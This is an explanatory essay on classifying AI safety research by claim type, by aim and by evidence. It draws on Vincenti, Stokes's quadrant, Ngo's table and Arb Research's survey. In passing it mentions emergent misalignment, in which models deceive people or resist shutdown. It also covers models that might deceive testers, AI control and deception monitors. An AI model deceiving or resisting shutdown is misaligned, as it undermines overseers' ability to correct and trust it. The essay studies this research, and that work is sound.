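# Telling advances in understanding from advances in technique in AI safety research

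## What the distinction separates and who needs it

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Some papers explain why a system behaves as it does, or why an attempt to control it failed. Others offer a method, such as a way to train a system or monitor it in use, and report that it makes the system safer by some measure. The two are easy to confuse because explanations often suggest methods, and working methods usually come with a proposed explanation of why they work. But engineers can have a method that works without knowing why, or a correct explanation that gives them nothing to act on. Philosophers and historians of technology wrote about this gap long before AI safety existed. People who fund, review or direct safety research now need this distinction when they judge what a result is worth.

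### Three kinds of claim

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may sometimes produce hate speech. One team might give the model a fixed set of prompts and report that it answers four in a hundred hatefully. This is a measurement claim, one about whether or how often a behaviour occurs, rather than why it occurs or how to change it.

Another team might look for the cause. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a philosophical paper about where the field's boundaries should run, mentions one in passing when it says that the hate speech and the bomb-making instructions that models produce both come from the text on which developers first trained them. This is an understanding claim, a claim to know something new about why or how AI systems behave as they do, or about what a safety concept means. Someone can make a claim about a concept without observing any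 system, for example by working out what it would mean for a system to be aligned (to pursue what its developers or users intend) and what follows when developers and users intend different things.

Suppose a team removes hateful text from the training data, retrains the model, and reports that its rate of hateful outputs fell from 4% to 1%. This is a technique claim, meaning a claim that a method makes a system safer, or a safety task easier, by a stated measure.

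Any of these claims can hold while the others fail. The filter might lower the rate because the team removed so much text that the retrained model writes worse on every subject and rarely produces a coherent insult. The technique claim would still hold by its stated measure, but the drop would be poor evidence that hateful text was the cause. Or the explanation might be right and the filter useless, because the same attitudes appear in text that no filter flags. And if the prompts look nothing like what users type, the rate is the wrong thing to measure. The classification should therefore apply to claims rather than papers. One paper often makes all three claims, and readers easily take the evidence for one as evidence for another.

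Measurement needs its own category because surveys of the field tend to count it as understanding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for example, include under research on "understanding current AI systems" tests of what a model can do, tests of how readily it produces harmful output, and red-teaming, in which testers play ill-intentioned users. They also include interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings. Their reason is that preventing harm requires knowing how systems behave in many settings. That is reasonable, but a failure rate doesn't explain why a system fails. They also report a common worry among researchers that evidence from behaviour alone will be too weak to guarantee safety, for instance because a system might deceive its testers. Interpretability is supposed to supply what the behavioural tests leave out, which is a reason to keep the two separate.

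### How the work is done and what it yields

The distinction between understanding and technique is often confused with the one between theoretical and experimental research, with theory paired with understanding and experiment with technique. "Theoretical" and "experimental" describe how researchers reach a conclusion, by proof and argument or by collecting data, whereas "understanding" and "technique" describe what they gain from it. Theoretical and experimental research can each produce either one, yet at least one classification rule in use equates "applied" with "empirical".

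| | The gain is understanding | The gain is a technique |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof or argument** | The argument that agents with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources | Debate, a way of supervising AI systems whose designers supported it with a proof |
| **Experiment** | Tracing a model's intermediate computations to find how it reaches an answer | Training a model on people's preferences between its outputs, then testing whether it behaves better |

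The top left cell holds the thesis of instrumental convergence, which rests on no data. If the argument is sound, it explains why a capable system might come into conflict with people even though nobody gave it a hostile goal. The bottom right cell holds reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This is useful because people can judge answers to complex language tasks more easily than they can write good ones.

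The usual pairing hides the other two cells. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that aims at a full causal story of a model's internal workings, is entirely experimental. Its practitioners intervene on a network and observe the effect. They hope to explain the model's computation as operations on features that people can recognise, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that such an explanation should also make behaviour easier to predict and steer.

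Debate is the reverse case. One AI system defends an answer against challenges from another, often a copy of itself, and a human supervisor who could not have assessed the answer alone decides who won. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed the method in 2018, supported it with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that ranks problems by the time or memory they take to solve. They modelled the supervisor as a judge with limited (polynomial) time. Shown a single answer with its supporting evidence, such a judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters who play optimally, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory however long it runs. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Success here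 is measured by the class of problems the judge can settle, and the proof establishes the gain, but only for ideal debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out whether people judge real debates well.

This cell is easy to overlook, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's map of the field shows. They sort research into non-empirical work on harms, empirical work on understanding current systems, and empirical work on preventing or mitigating harm. This divides empirical work by what it produces but leaves theory undivided. They put debate in the mitigation group with data filters and preference training, so the map doesn't show the mathematics behind it.

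Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, observed in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001) that research in science and in engineering looks much the same. Both can use theory, experiment, or any mix of the two. They differ in their goals, which are knowledge for science and practice for engineering.

His example comes from wind-tunnel work that he directed between 1946 and 1948. Allen Puckett had calculated the drag on triangular wings at supersonic speed, assuming frictionless air, and found that drag should fall sharply if designers moved the line of greatest thickness towards the front of the wing. Vincenti's group built one wing with that line 20 per cent of the way back and another with it at 50 per cent, and found that the first had more drag. To find out why, the group spent about a month adapting a British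 method for making airflow visible. They coated the wings with a liquid that dries faster under turbulent air than under smooth air. Smooth flow covered about a quarter of the first wing and about three quarters of the second. The pressure pattern that reduced drag in Puckett's calculation was also causing turbulence, which increased friction.

Puckett derived a design technique from theory, and the technique failed its test. The experiment then produced an explanation. Vincenti called this sort of research "engineering science", work that someone could mistake for pure science if they couldn't see its practical purpose. Much AI safety research that aims at understanding probably belongs in the same category.

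### Older versions of the distinction

Philosophers usually start from Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that something is so. His best-known argument is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out in several versions. If every intelligent act required first considering some proposition, nobody could begin, because considering a proposition is also something people do well or badly, and doing it intelligently would require first considering another. Ryle added that no list of truths would turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one.

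Later philosophers, called "intellectualists", replied that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". On a simple version of their view, knowing how to swim means knowing that some particular way of swimming is a way to swim. They stop the regress by denying that people must deliberately consider what they know before they act on it. The hard case for them is a person who watches a swimmer and correctly believes "that is a way I could swim", but would drown if they tried. Many intellectualists answer that the person must grasp the proposition in a distinctively practical way, a notion critics find obscure or question-begging.

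A reader of safety papers can leave this dispute open, because Ryle's knowing how is an ability that a person has, whereas a technique in a paper is a written procedure that strangers should be able to follow. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, similarly define a method as a specification of how to achieve a specified result. They add that many engineering methods are not mechanical recipes, so their results depend on the knowledge and skill of whoever applies them. Applying a written technique can therefore still require some of Ryle's knowing how. A training method may work for the team that devised it and fail elsewhere because the paper leaves out what the team knew how to do.

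Vincenti's 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* was the best-known attempt to map engineering knowledge. Vincenti argued that technology is "an autonomous body of knowledge" (quoted in Schmidt 2008), distinct from the science it interacts with. He listed seven activities by which engineers gain knowledge, and transfer from science is only one of them. The others are invention, theoretical research, experimental research, design practice, production and direct trial. Stacey and colleagues accept most of his scheme but complain that it has no proper place for methods.

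The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, uses a pair of terms that fits research claims better than Ryle's. As the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains them, propositional knowledge describes regularities in nature and shows why something works, while prescriptive knowledge consists of the instructions, drawings or recipes for making it work. On Mokyr's account, inventors before the Industrial Revolution relied mostly on prescriptive knowledge. Because they didn't know why a thing worked, they had trouble building on it, and some worked on perpetual motion machines that the right theory would have shown to be hopeless. Sustained growth began when the two kinds of knowledge started to contribute to each other.

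The steam engine is the standard example of technique running ahead of understanding. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly reduced its fuel use later in the century. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work that explains an engine's efficiency, dates from Sadi Carnot's essay of 1824 and from work around 1850. Engineers therefore improved the engine for about a century without thermodynamics, but they did have other theory to draw on. The Nobel Prize account credits improvements in the engine to contemporary insights into atmospheric pressure and vacuums. When someone claims that a safety technique "works without understanding", we should likewise ask which understanding is missing.

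In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why. If he had been able to point to bacteria, his advice might have spread sooner.

### Who needs the classification

Funders need the distinction because explanations and methods should be judged by different standards, and a funder who applies the wrong one will turn down good work. William Hammack and John Anderson argue in *Working in the Penumbra of Understanding*, a 2022 essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the popular idea that science discovers and engineering merely applies directs money towards headline discoveries and away from innovation. One of their examples is the chemical engineer Frances Arnold, who wanted an enzyme that would work in a harsh solvent. She made mutated versions, kept the ones that performed best,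 and repeated the cycle ten times. The resulting enzyme worked in the solvent almost as well as the original did in water. Scientists objected that this was not science because it added nothing to the understanding of protein function. It did add nothing to that understanding, but the method won her a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Hammack and Anderson argue for engineering, and they pick examples in which technique came first. Mokyr's example of perpetual motion machines illustrates the risk of pursuing technique without theory. A funder who pays only for methods will eventually pay for a dead end that a modest amount of theory would have exposed.

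Reviewers of safety papers can mistakenly demand a mechanism from authors who claimed only that their method works. They can also make the opposite mistake and accept an explanation for a better score just because the score improved, which is harder to notice.

The distinction also matters to laboratories that use AI systems to do part of their research. When a claim about technique comes with a stated measure, an automated researcher can try to improve that number and its supervisors can inspect it. Most claims about understanding come with no such number, so somebody has to judge whether the explanation is right. If a laboratory reports both kinds of work as a single total for "safety research", that total can rise while the work on explanations makes no progress.

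### Too much theory, too little science

Researchers' complaints about their field are hard to interpret without these distinctions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports the results of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the field's mistakes, nine of the experts named an over-reliance on theoretical arguments, chiefly those for AI risk in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Alex Turner, for example, disputed Bostrom's warning that reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise reward and so leads it to seize control of its reward signal. Turner said that certain systems might turn out that way, but that nothing in reinforcement learning makes it inevitable.

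Four interviewees extended the complaint to research itself, mostly past research. Two of them pointed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and influential safety organisation, and its reliance on idealised mathematical models of agents. Evan Hubinger defended the institute, arguing that theory was the best anyone could do when there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. By the time of his interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. Adam Gleave shared the general complaint but warned against overcorrecting.

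Interviewees thought a "fundamental science" of AI was among the main things that could help prevent a catastrophe. Four thought anything that improves society's understanding of the problem is robustly helpful. Richard Ngo, who separates "science" aimed at understanding from "engineering" aimed at building powerful systems, called it "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps".

The two findings are compatible because the complaint was about theory as a method, while the wish was for understanding, which is a kind of result. Ngo was asking for work in the bottom left cell of the table. His example of good fundamental research was Epoch AI, which collects and analyses data on AI development, and he contrasted it with reports that he found too high-level to be robust.

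The interviewer pointed out that knowing more about how AI works may help developers build more capable systems sooner. Ajeya Cotra compared this to cars driving through fog towards spikes and a cliff, with piles of gold along the way. Clearing the fog lets the cars go faster, but she argued that it is still worth doing if they are already heading for the cliff. This persuaded the interviewer that more understanding is good on average.

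These numbers are weak evidence. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and each count includes only the people who happened to raise a point, so the other eight did not necessarily approve of the field's reliance on theory. Several interviewees criticised MIRI's work, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

### AI safety as a branch of safety engineering

Some writers would settle the matter by defining AI safety as part of safety engineering, the established discipline of finding the hazards in a system such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to reduce the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the strong form of this proposal the Engineering Conception. On their own preferred definition, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that the Engineering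 Conception would add nothing to this definition if it meant only that both fields try to reduce harm. It must also hold that safety engineering has distinctive methods, and that work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI.

Much current research passes that test. Checking whether a model stays reliable when its inputs change or an attacker tampers with them is recognisable reliability engineering, and so is detecting abnormal inputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also count research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it elsewhere, because this research amounts to identifying a hazard. The Engineering Conception therefore admits explanations as well as techniques, provided that researchers reach those explanations by an engineer's methods.

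They object that the definition excludes work that uses no such method, including the argument for instrumental convergence, attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe, conceptual work on what alignment requires, and governance proposals such as licensing models according to the computing power used to train them. All of this work aims to prevent harm, and much of it has long been central to the field, so a definition that excludes it fails to explain what holds the field together.

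Harding and Kirk-Giannini also make a practical argument. The boundaries of a field affect what its members read, how they judge one another's work and whom governments consult as experts. They compare two research communities that rank projects purely by how much they are expected to reduce harm, but the second considers only engineering projects. They argue that the second would do worse because it rules out useful work in advance. Restricting the field to engineering would also let companies claim to be committed to safety while ignoring relevant theoretical and social research. The gap would be widest for harms from AI systems that act on their own, which have no counterpart in traditional safety engineering.

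The way this comparison is set up nearly guarantees its result. It assumes that people can estimate how much a conceptual argument will contribute about as well as they can for a robustness test. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves remark, when discussing research on future systems, that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that already exist. A funder who can't tell good conceptual work from bad has some reason to prefer projects with engineering methods, even if they agree that the field is wider than engineering. The strength of that reason depends on whether there are workable tests for non-engineering claims.

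## Sorting research by what it is for

Vincenti separated science from engineering by their goals, and most schemes for classifying research start from the same idea. They classify a project by what the researchers or their funders want the results for. Anyone can apply this test, even to a project that has not begun. But it works less well in AI safety than in chemistry, because nearly everyone in AI safety would name the same purpose.

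### Basic research, applied research and development

Statisticians around the world sort research spending by the definitions in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which have stayed the same in substance for more than half a century. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work that people do mainly to learn what underlies the things they observe, with no specific use in mind. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but mainly for a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on research and practical experience, and adds to that knowledge, to create or improve products or processes.

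In one of the OECD's examples, studying a class of polymer-forming reactions under various conditions is basic research. Trying to optimise one of those reactions to produce polymers with particular mechanical properties is applied research. Scaling up the optimised process from the laboratory and investigating ways to make the polymer and products from it is experimental development.

The three activities differ in the expected use of their results, not in whether they produce new knowledge, which all three must do. When the expected use is unclear, the OECD suggests asking how soon the project is likely to produce results that people can apply, and how wide a range of fields could apply them.

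Applied research can produce understanding as well as technique. One of the OECD's examples of applied research in computer science is a project to reduce spam by studying how it works as a business, what spammers do and what motivates them. That project would first produce an explanation. A safety team might likewise study why certain prompts get past a chatbot's refusals so that it can block them. The team makes an understanding claim when it reports the cause, and a technique claim only when it reports that the block works.

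The OECD also distinguishes routine measurement from research. In its example, recording daily temperatures is a standard procedure and does not count as research, but investigating a new way to measure temperature does. By the same reasoning, running an established benchmark on the latest model is routine, while devising a test for a behaviour that nobody could previously measure is research.

The OECD divides basic research into pure and oriented. Pure basic research seeks no economic or social benefit. Oriented basic research has no specific use in view, but researchers expect it to supply a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. Some research on energy saving is oriented basic research, and so is much of interpretability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety by its aim of reducing harm, so on their view no AI safety research could be pure basic research.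 Most of it would be either oriented basic or applied. These two differ in how specific the intended use is, and authors can change that with a sentence in the introduction.

### Pasteur's quadrant

The contrast between basic and applied research owes much of its influence to *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led American scientific work during the Second World War. Bush held that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, but that it still sets the pace of technological improvement. Readers took this to mean that basic research leads to applied research, which leads to development. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes challenged that picture, using Louis Pasteur, the founder of microbiology, as his model case.

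Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, asked where Louis Pasteur belongs on the line from basic to applied research. Pasteur wanted to understand disease at the most fundamental level, and he also wanted to deal with anthrax in sheep, rabies in people, and spoilage in milk and wine. Placing him in the middle would suggest that he cared moderately about each aim, when he cared fully about both. Stokes therefore replaced the line with two questions: whether the work seeks fundamental understanding, and whether considerations of use guide it.

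| | Use does not guide the work | Use guides the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | No name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr had no immediate use in mind when he worked towards a model of the atom. Edison wanted commercial electric lighting and, according to Stokes, gave his staff no time to think about the deeper significance of what they found. One night he heated a filament in a vacuum, noticed what is now called the Edison effect, wrote it in his notebook and moved on. Stokes suggests that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about the effect.

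Stokes also describes Irving Langmuir, who became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components made at General Electric. Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out the physics of these surfaces, and the same work laid the basis for company patents. Scientists had never seen such surfaces until the components were made. Stokes expected more and more science to explain things that first appear in technology.

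AI safety research looks a lot like Langmuir's. In emergent misalignment, for example, a language model trained further on one narrow antisocial task then deceives people or resists shutdown in settings unrelated to that task. No one could have studied this before language models existed, and the researchers who study it want both to explain it and to stop it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, attaches a "theory of change" to most lines of research, a short account of how the work might make AI safer. Many of these accounts combine explanation and use. In reverse engineering, which tries to recover the algorithms inside a network, researchers hope that a mechanical understanding will let them predict what a model does in novel situations and then modify its goals safely. Even for agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical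 study of agency, goals and rational choice, Arb Research lists the eventual design of safe architectures as the last step.

Both of these belong in Pasteur's quadrant. Stokes's question about use can't divide AI safety research, because having an intended use is what makes it safety research. Only his question about fundamental understanding can, by separating Pasteur's quadrant from Edison's. Answering it requires deciding how much explanation researchers must seek before it counts as fundamental, and Stokes saw no reason to treat either question as strictly yes-or-no.

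Stokes declined to name the remaining quadrant but insisted that it was not empty. Some measurement work probably belongs there, such as logging how often models refuse requests with no theory to test and no plan for using the numbers. A 2026 conference abstract, *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, proposes to name the quadrant after Enrico Fermi and to fill it with work that starts from existing knowledge and ends in a new use, as nuclear physics led to the atom bomb. Such work hardly fits there by Stokes's questions, because considerations of use plainly guided the bomb. The abstract does usefully distinguish two directions of research, since Pasteur started from practical problems such as winemaking and arrived at new science, while the bomb's designers went the other way. Some safety researchers start from a training method that behaves oddly and look for the reason, and others start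 from a finding about a network's internals and use it to build a monitor.

### Ngo's three-by-three table

Richard Ngo, one of FAR AI's interviewees, drew up a table specifically for AI research, to replace the usual division between "alignment research" and "capabilities research". People tend to separate the two by impact, that is, by whether the work makes AI systems better aligned or merely more capable. Ngo thinks alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, and that applying the terms to research causes problems.

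Nobody can reliably foresee the impact of research. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks. Techniques that catch a model's mistakes can also clean up the data for training the next one. Researchers at MIRI thought even their work on agent foundations might speed up AI development, which is partly why they kept it secret.

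Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who expect alignment to be very hard, as Yudkowsky does, regard most existing work as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended research on human feedback. Most machine-learning research, which Ngo calls applications research, improves performance in some narrow domain and has little bearing on either alignment or general capabilities.

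Ngo therefore looked for properties of the work itself. His rows start from the familiar contrast between engineering and science, then split science in two using terms from the history of psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner described patterns of behaviour and held that science could not study mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that stimulus and response could not explain how people handle an enormous range of new sentences, and psychologists eventually studied cognition as well as behaviour. Ngo expects a similar change in AI. He argues that once a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, it becomes hard to predict what it will do without studying what happens inside it.

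Ngo's columns describe which behaviour the researchers worry about. Most machine-learning researchers try to improve average performance. Alignment researchers care more about the worst things a model might do, which may be very rare and may happen mainly when the model expects nobody to notice. He compares this to computer security, which requires different skills from ordinary programming and usually gets neglected unless some team makes it a priority. The pessimistic case falls between the average case and the worst case.

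| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means building larger models and training them on more data. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that someone has designed to fool the model. Optimisation science is the study of the algorithms that train networks. Scalable oversight covers ways, such as debate, of supervising AI systems on work that people struggle to check unaided. Researchers on AI control assume that a model may be working against them and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Concept-based interpretability is the search for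 patterns in a network's activity that match human concepts.

Ngo calls work near the bottom right corner of his table alignment research and work near the top left capabilities research, with a spectrum in between. The table is partly a recommendation, because he would like more people to move towards the bottom right.

This sorting also doesn't map neatly onto the distinction between claims about understanding and claims about technique. Scalable oversight and AI control are in a science row, but researchers in both areas mostly propose methods and report how well they perform. The original case for debate, for instance, was a technique claim backed by a proof. Because the row shows how researchers approach a problem, it indicates their aims fairly well but is a poor guide to what a given paper delivers.

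Ngo admits that where each subfield belongs is subjective, and he gives adversarial robustness as a hard case. Researchers have done plenty of rigorous scientific work on the inputs that fool models, but he put the subfield under engineering because the best defences so far look fairly hacky and unprincipled. That reason concerns results, whereas the rest of the table sorts subfields by approach. If someone found a principled defence, adversarial robustness would presumably move down a row, even if its researchers' aims hadn't changed.

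### How one survey filled in the table

Arb Research's reviewers applied Ngo's table to the whole field in 2025. They classified about 70 research agendas instead of individual papers, according to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*. An agenda is a group of papers and people that share methods, aims or simply leaders and collaborators. It can be as tight as one laboratory's research programme or as loose as everything companies do to adjust their models after initial training. One paper may appear under several agendas.

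The reviewers describe the labels as their "best guess". They spent about two hours on each entry and say they specialise in almost none of the subjects, though they asked 50 safety researchers to look over the parts closest to their expertise. They also describe the columns as an agenda's "implied optimism", or how favourable a world its researchers seem to expect. This is not quite what Ngo meant, since he asked which behaviour the researchers are trying to improve.

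Alongside these labels, they listed the standard alignment problems that each agenda would help with if it succeeded, such as the difficulty of specifying human values. This sorts the agendas by impact, which Ngo had tried to avoid, although assuming success removes part of his objection.

The table below counts the labels that Arb Research gave 47 agendas in its review. It leaves out several entries that have no label in the text, two entries on whom and what to align, and the section on evaluations, which is mostly measurement work.

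| Approach | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case | Mixed or varies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Behavioural | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Cognitive | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Two approaches | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Maths or philosophy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Varies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 14 | 16 | 13 | 4 | 47 |

There are more cognitive agendas than engineering ones, but this is a poor guide to how many people work on each kind, because the count gives a small programme with a distinctive name the same weight as the largest activity in the industry. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, which adjusts models by optimising their outputs and counts here as a single engineering agenda. They estimate that 100 to 200 work on reverse engineering, a cognitive agenda.

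The reviewers gave eleven agendas two labels. Seven of those pair engineering with cognitive science, so they also fall in Pasteur's quadrant. The reviewers added a label that is not in Ngo's table, "maths / philosophy", which they used alone for two agendas and in combination for a third. It fits poorly in the list because it names a method, while the others describe what researchers try to learn or build.

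The two axes are strongly related. Nine of the 11 engineering agendas have the average-case label, and 16 of the 18 cognitive ones have one of the harder labels. No purely engineering agenda is labelled worst-case. Perhaps people who expect AI systems to deceive them study the internals because they don't trust the behaviour. Or perhaps the reviewers treated an interest in the internals as a sign of pessimism. The labels would look the same either way, so the pattern isn't good evidence that engineers ignore worst cases.

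Comparing the reviewers' labels with Ngo's own placements shows how much judgement the table requires. Both put agent foundations in the same cell. Ngo called human feedback pessimistic, but it falls under iterative alignment, which the reviewers call average-case. Mechanistic interpretability moves from pessimistic to worst-case if its counterpart is reverse engineering, and the reviewers add an engineering label to AI control. Scalable oversight no longer fits in one cell, because the reviewers call debate worst-case and a mixture of engineering and cognitive science, but label the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones as average-case engineering.

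### Testing some of the labels

Steering means changing a model's internal activity or its word probabilities while it runs, without retraining it. *Inference-time* (2025), the steering entry on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website, labels steering average-case engineering. The review labels another agenda, activation engineering, as both engineering and cognitive, although it also involves changing a model's internal activity to steer its outputs. Activation engineering gets both labels because, according to its theory of change, researchers may intervene on the activity either to test a theory about what it represents or just to add another layer of defence. A reader therefore can't infer the aim from the intervention.

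The engineering label on the steering entry may not reflect a separate judgement. The entry's theory of change repeats, word for word, the one for iterative alignment as a whole, and so does the theory of change in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025). Both entries probably took their label from the group above them.

In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't develop a general tendency to misbehave once the instruction is removed. It fits the engineering label because it is a method with a measurable result. But it depends on a claim about how models generalise from what they learn, and that claim could be wrong even if the method works. Arb Research also list one of the inoculation papers, by Daniel Tan and colleagues, under character training, which has a cognitive label, so the same paper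 counts as engineering in one place and cognitive science in another.

If the labels stand for purposes, the hardest one to defend is the reviewers' "cognitive" label for pragmatic interpretability. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), practitioners use lightweight tools to build monitors and controls with an "immediate, measurable impact", and don't pursue complete reverse-engineering. Those are engineering aims, whether or not interpretability should have them.

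The engineering and cognitive labels seem to be based on where the researchers look. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, is labeled as engineering, while lie and deception detectors, many of which read the model's internal activity, are labeled as cognitive. Both are meant to catch a model that is deceiving people, and they differ mainly in the material they inspect.

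### From "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" and "white-box"

In 2025, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety replaced the top-level categories of its taxonomy, "control" and "understanding", with "black-box" and "white-box". Black-box research works with a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box research looks at its internals. The review says it made the change to keep up with changes in the field.

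The old division by purpose came close to separating technique from understanding, but the new one sorts research by its access to the model's internals. Treating white-box research as research for understanding would therefore misclassify a good deal of work. The reviewers' heading for the black-box half describes it as research to "understand and control current model behaviour", so both of the old categories now fit inside it. That half includes work on emergent misalignment and the study of strange model behaviour as data for theory. The white-box half includes pragmatic interpretability and activation engineering, whose practitioners often want tools. Unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model, uses both kinds of access but is placed in the black-box half.

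With this change, two people sorting the same papers should agree more often, because a reader can usually check whether a paper used a model's internals but has to infer its purpose. However, the top level of the survey no longer shows whether the field is learning more or building more. Comparing the sizes of the editions would not show this either. The 2025 review has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024, and the reviewers attribute the increase both to the field's growth and to having looked harder.

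### How far a stated aim can be trusted

Most of what someone classifying research knows about its purpose comes from the researchers, who have reasons to describe it in particular ways. Stokes recounts that a *Fortune* reporter went to a meeting of the American Physical Society in 1948 and found that the Office of Naval Research had supported 80 per cent of the papers. Physicists could present this work as pure science and the Navy could count it as defence research, without either lying. Similarly, an interpretability paper can be basic science to its authors and a step towards a lie detector to the company that employs them, so a label based on purpose needs to specify whose purpose it records.

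A survey's account of a research agenda's aim is further removed from the researchers, because the surveyors often reconstruct the aim themselves. For example, in Arb Research's theory of change for sparse autoencoders, researchers first obtain a principled decomposition of a network's activity and then identify deception and other misbehaviour. A team could work on the first step for years and never attempt the second, and the survey would still list a practical purpose for the agenda.

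Research can also have more than one aim, as the 11 double labels show. The OECD accepts that some projects fit more than one of its categories. For example, the search for a new treatment during an epidemic may involve both basic and applied research, sometimes by the same staff. The OECD recommends classifying each project separately and subdividing it where necessary. AI safety papers can naturally be subdivided by claim, so a paper on inoculation prompting could have one label for reporting less misbehaviour and another for explaining the drop.

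The most serious weakness of sorting research by its aim is that the aim does not show what the research achieved. Edison was trying to develop a lamp when he noticed an effect that could have led him to the electron. Vincenti's group set out to test a wing design and ended up explaining why it failed. In both cases, a label based on the aim would have been accurate at first but misleading by the end.

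A funder reading a proposal has little besides its aim to classify it by, because there are no results yet. The aim also determines which kind of success to check for later. But if the research is still sorted by aim after the results arrive, a failed attempt at explanation will count as an advance in understanding.

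## Sorting research by the evidence it rests on

A reader can sort finished papers by how they support their conclusions, whether with a theorem, an argument, an experiment or a summary of other people's work, regardless of their stated aims. This takes less guesswork than inferring what the authors wanted. Two surveys have sorted papers this way, one covering AI research in general in 1990 and one covering AI safety up to 2023.

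### Models and systems at AAAI-90

AAAI, the main American association for AI research, received 926 submissions for its 1990 conference and accepted 160. For Paul Cohen's *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1991), one person read all the accepted papers and coded 150 of them, leaving out ten that he didn't understand or couldn't fit into the scheme.

The coding form had 19 fields. Six recorded what a paper set out to do, such as define a model, prove theorems about it, or present an algorithm or a system. Ten recorded how it tried to convince the reader, for example with a worked example, repeated trials, a comparison or a prediction. A "model" here is an abstract, usually mathematical, description of how a program behaves or of what affects its behaviour, not a trained neural network. A "system" is a program with several components that together do a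 job too big for one algorithm.

The table regroups the survey's counts. "Expectations" covers hypotheses and predictions, follow-up experiments, and unexpected or negative results.

| What the paper dealt with | Papers | Demonstrated performance | Showed expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models only | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| Models and algorithms | 43 | 7 | 10 |
| Algorithms only | 36 | 24 | 11 |
| Systems only | 37 | 8 | 4 |
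| Systems with models or algorithms | 8 | 5 | 5 |

One paper fitted none of these groups. Cohen called the 104 papers in the first three rows "model-centred" and the 37 in the fourth "system-centred". Only the eight in the last row combined both approaches.

Model-centred researchers mostly worked on simplified puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. About three quarters of their papers gave an abstract example of this sort or no example at all. System-centred researchers preferred real tasks or simulations of them, but only 43% of their papers analysed what they had built, compared with 79% of model-centred papers.

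Only 25 of the 150 papers offered a hypothesis or prediction. A claim that a program works didn't count on its own, and neither did a proof of how slowly an algorithm runs in the worst case, since such a proof doesn't show how often the worst case occurs.

### Why a working program was not enough

Cohen concluded that neither building models nor building systems could support the design and analysis of AI systems by itself. Model-builders risked solving formal problems that never arise in practice. System-builders typically reported that their program produced some behaviour, which tested nothing because nobody had claimed that such a program was impossible. A demonstration also doesn't show why the program works, when it will fail, or whether another design would do better. For Cohen, understanding a system means being able to predict, with some success, how changes to its design or surroundings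 will affect its behaviour.

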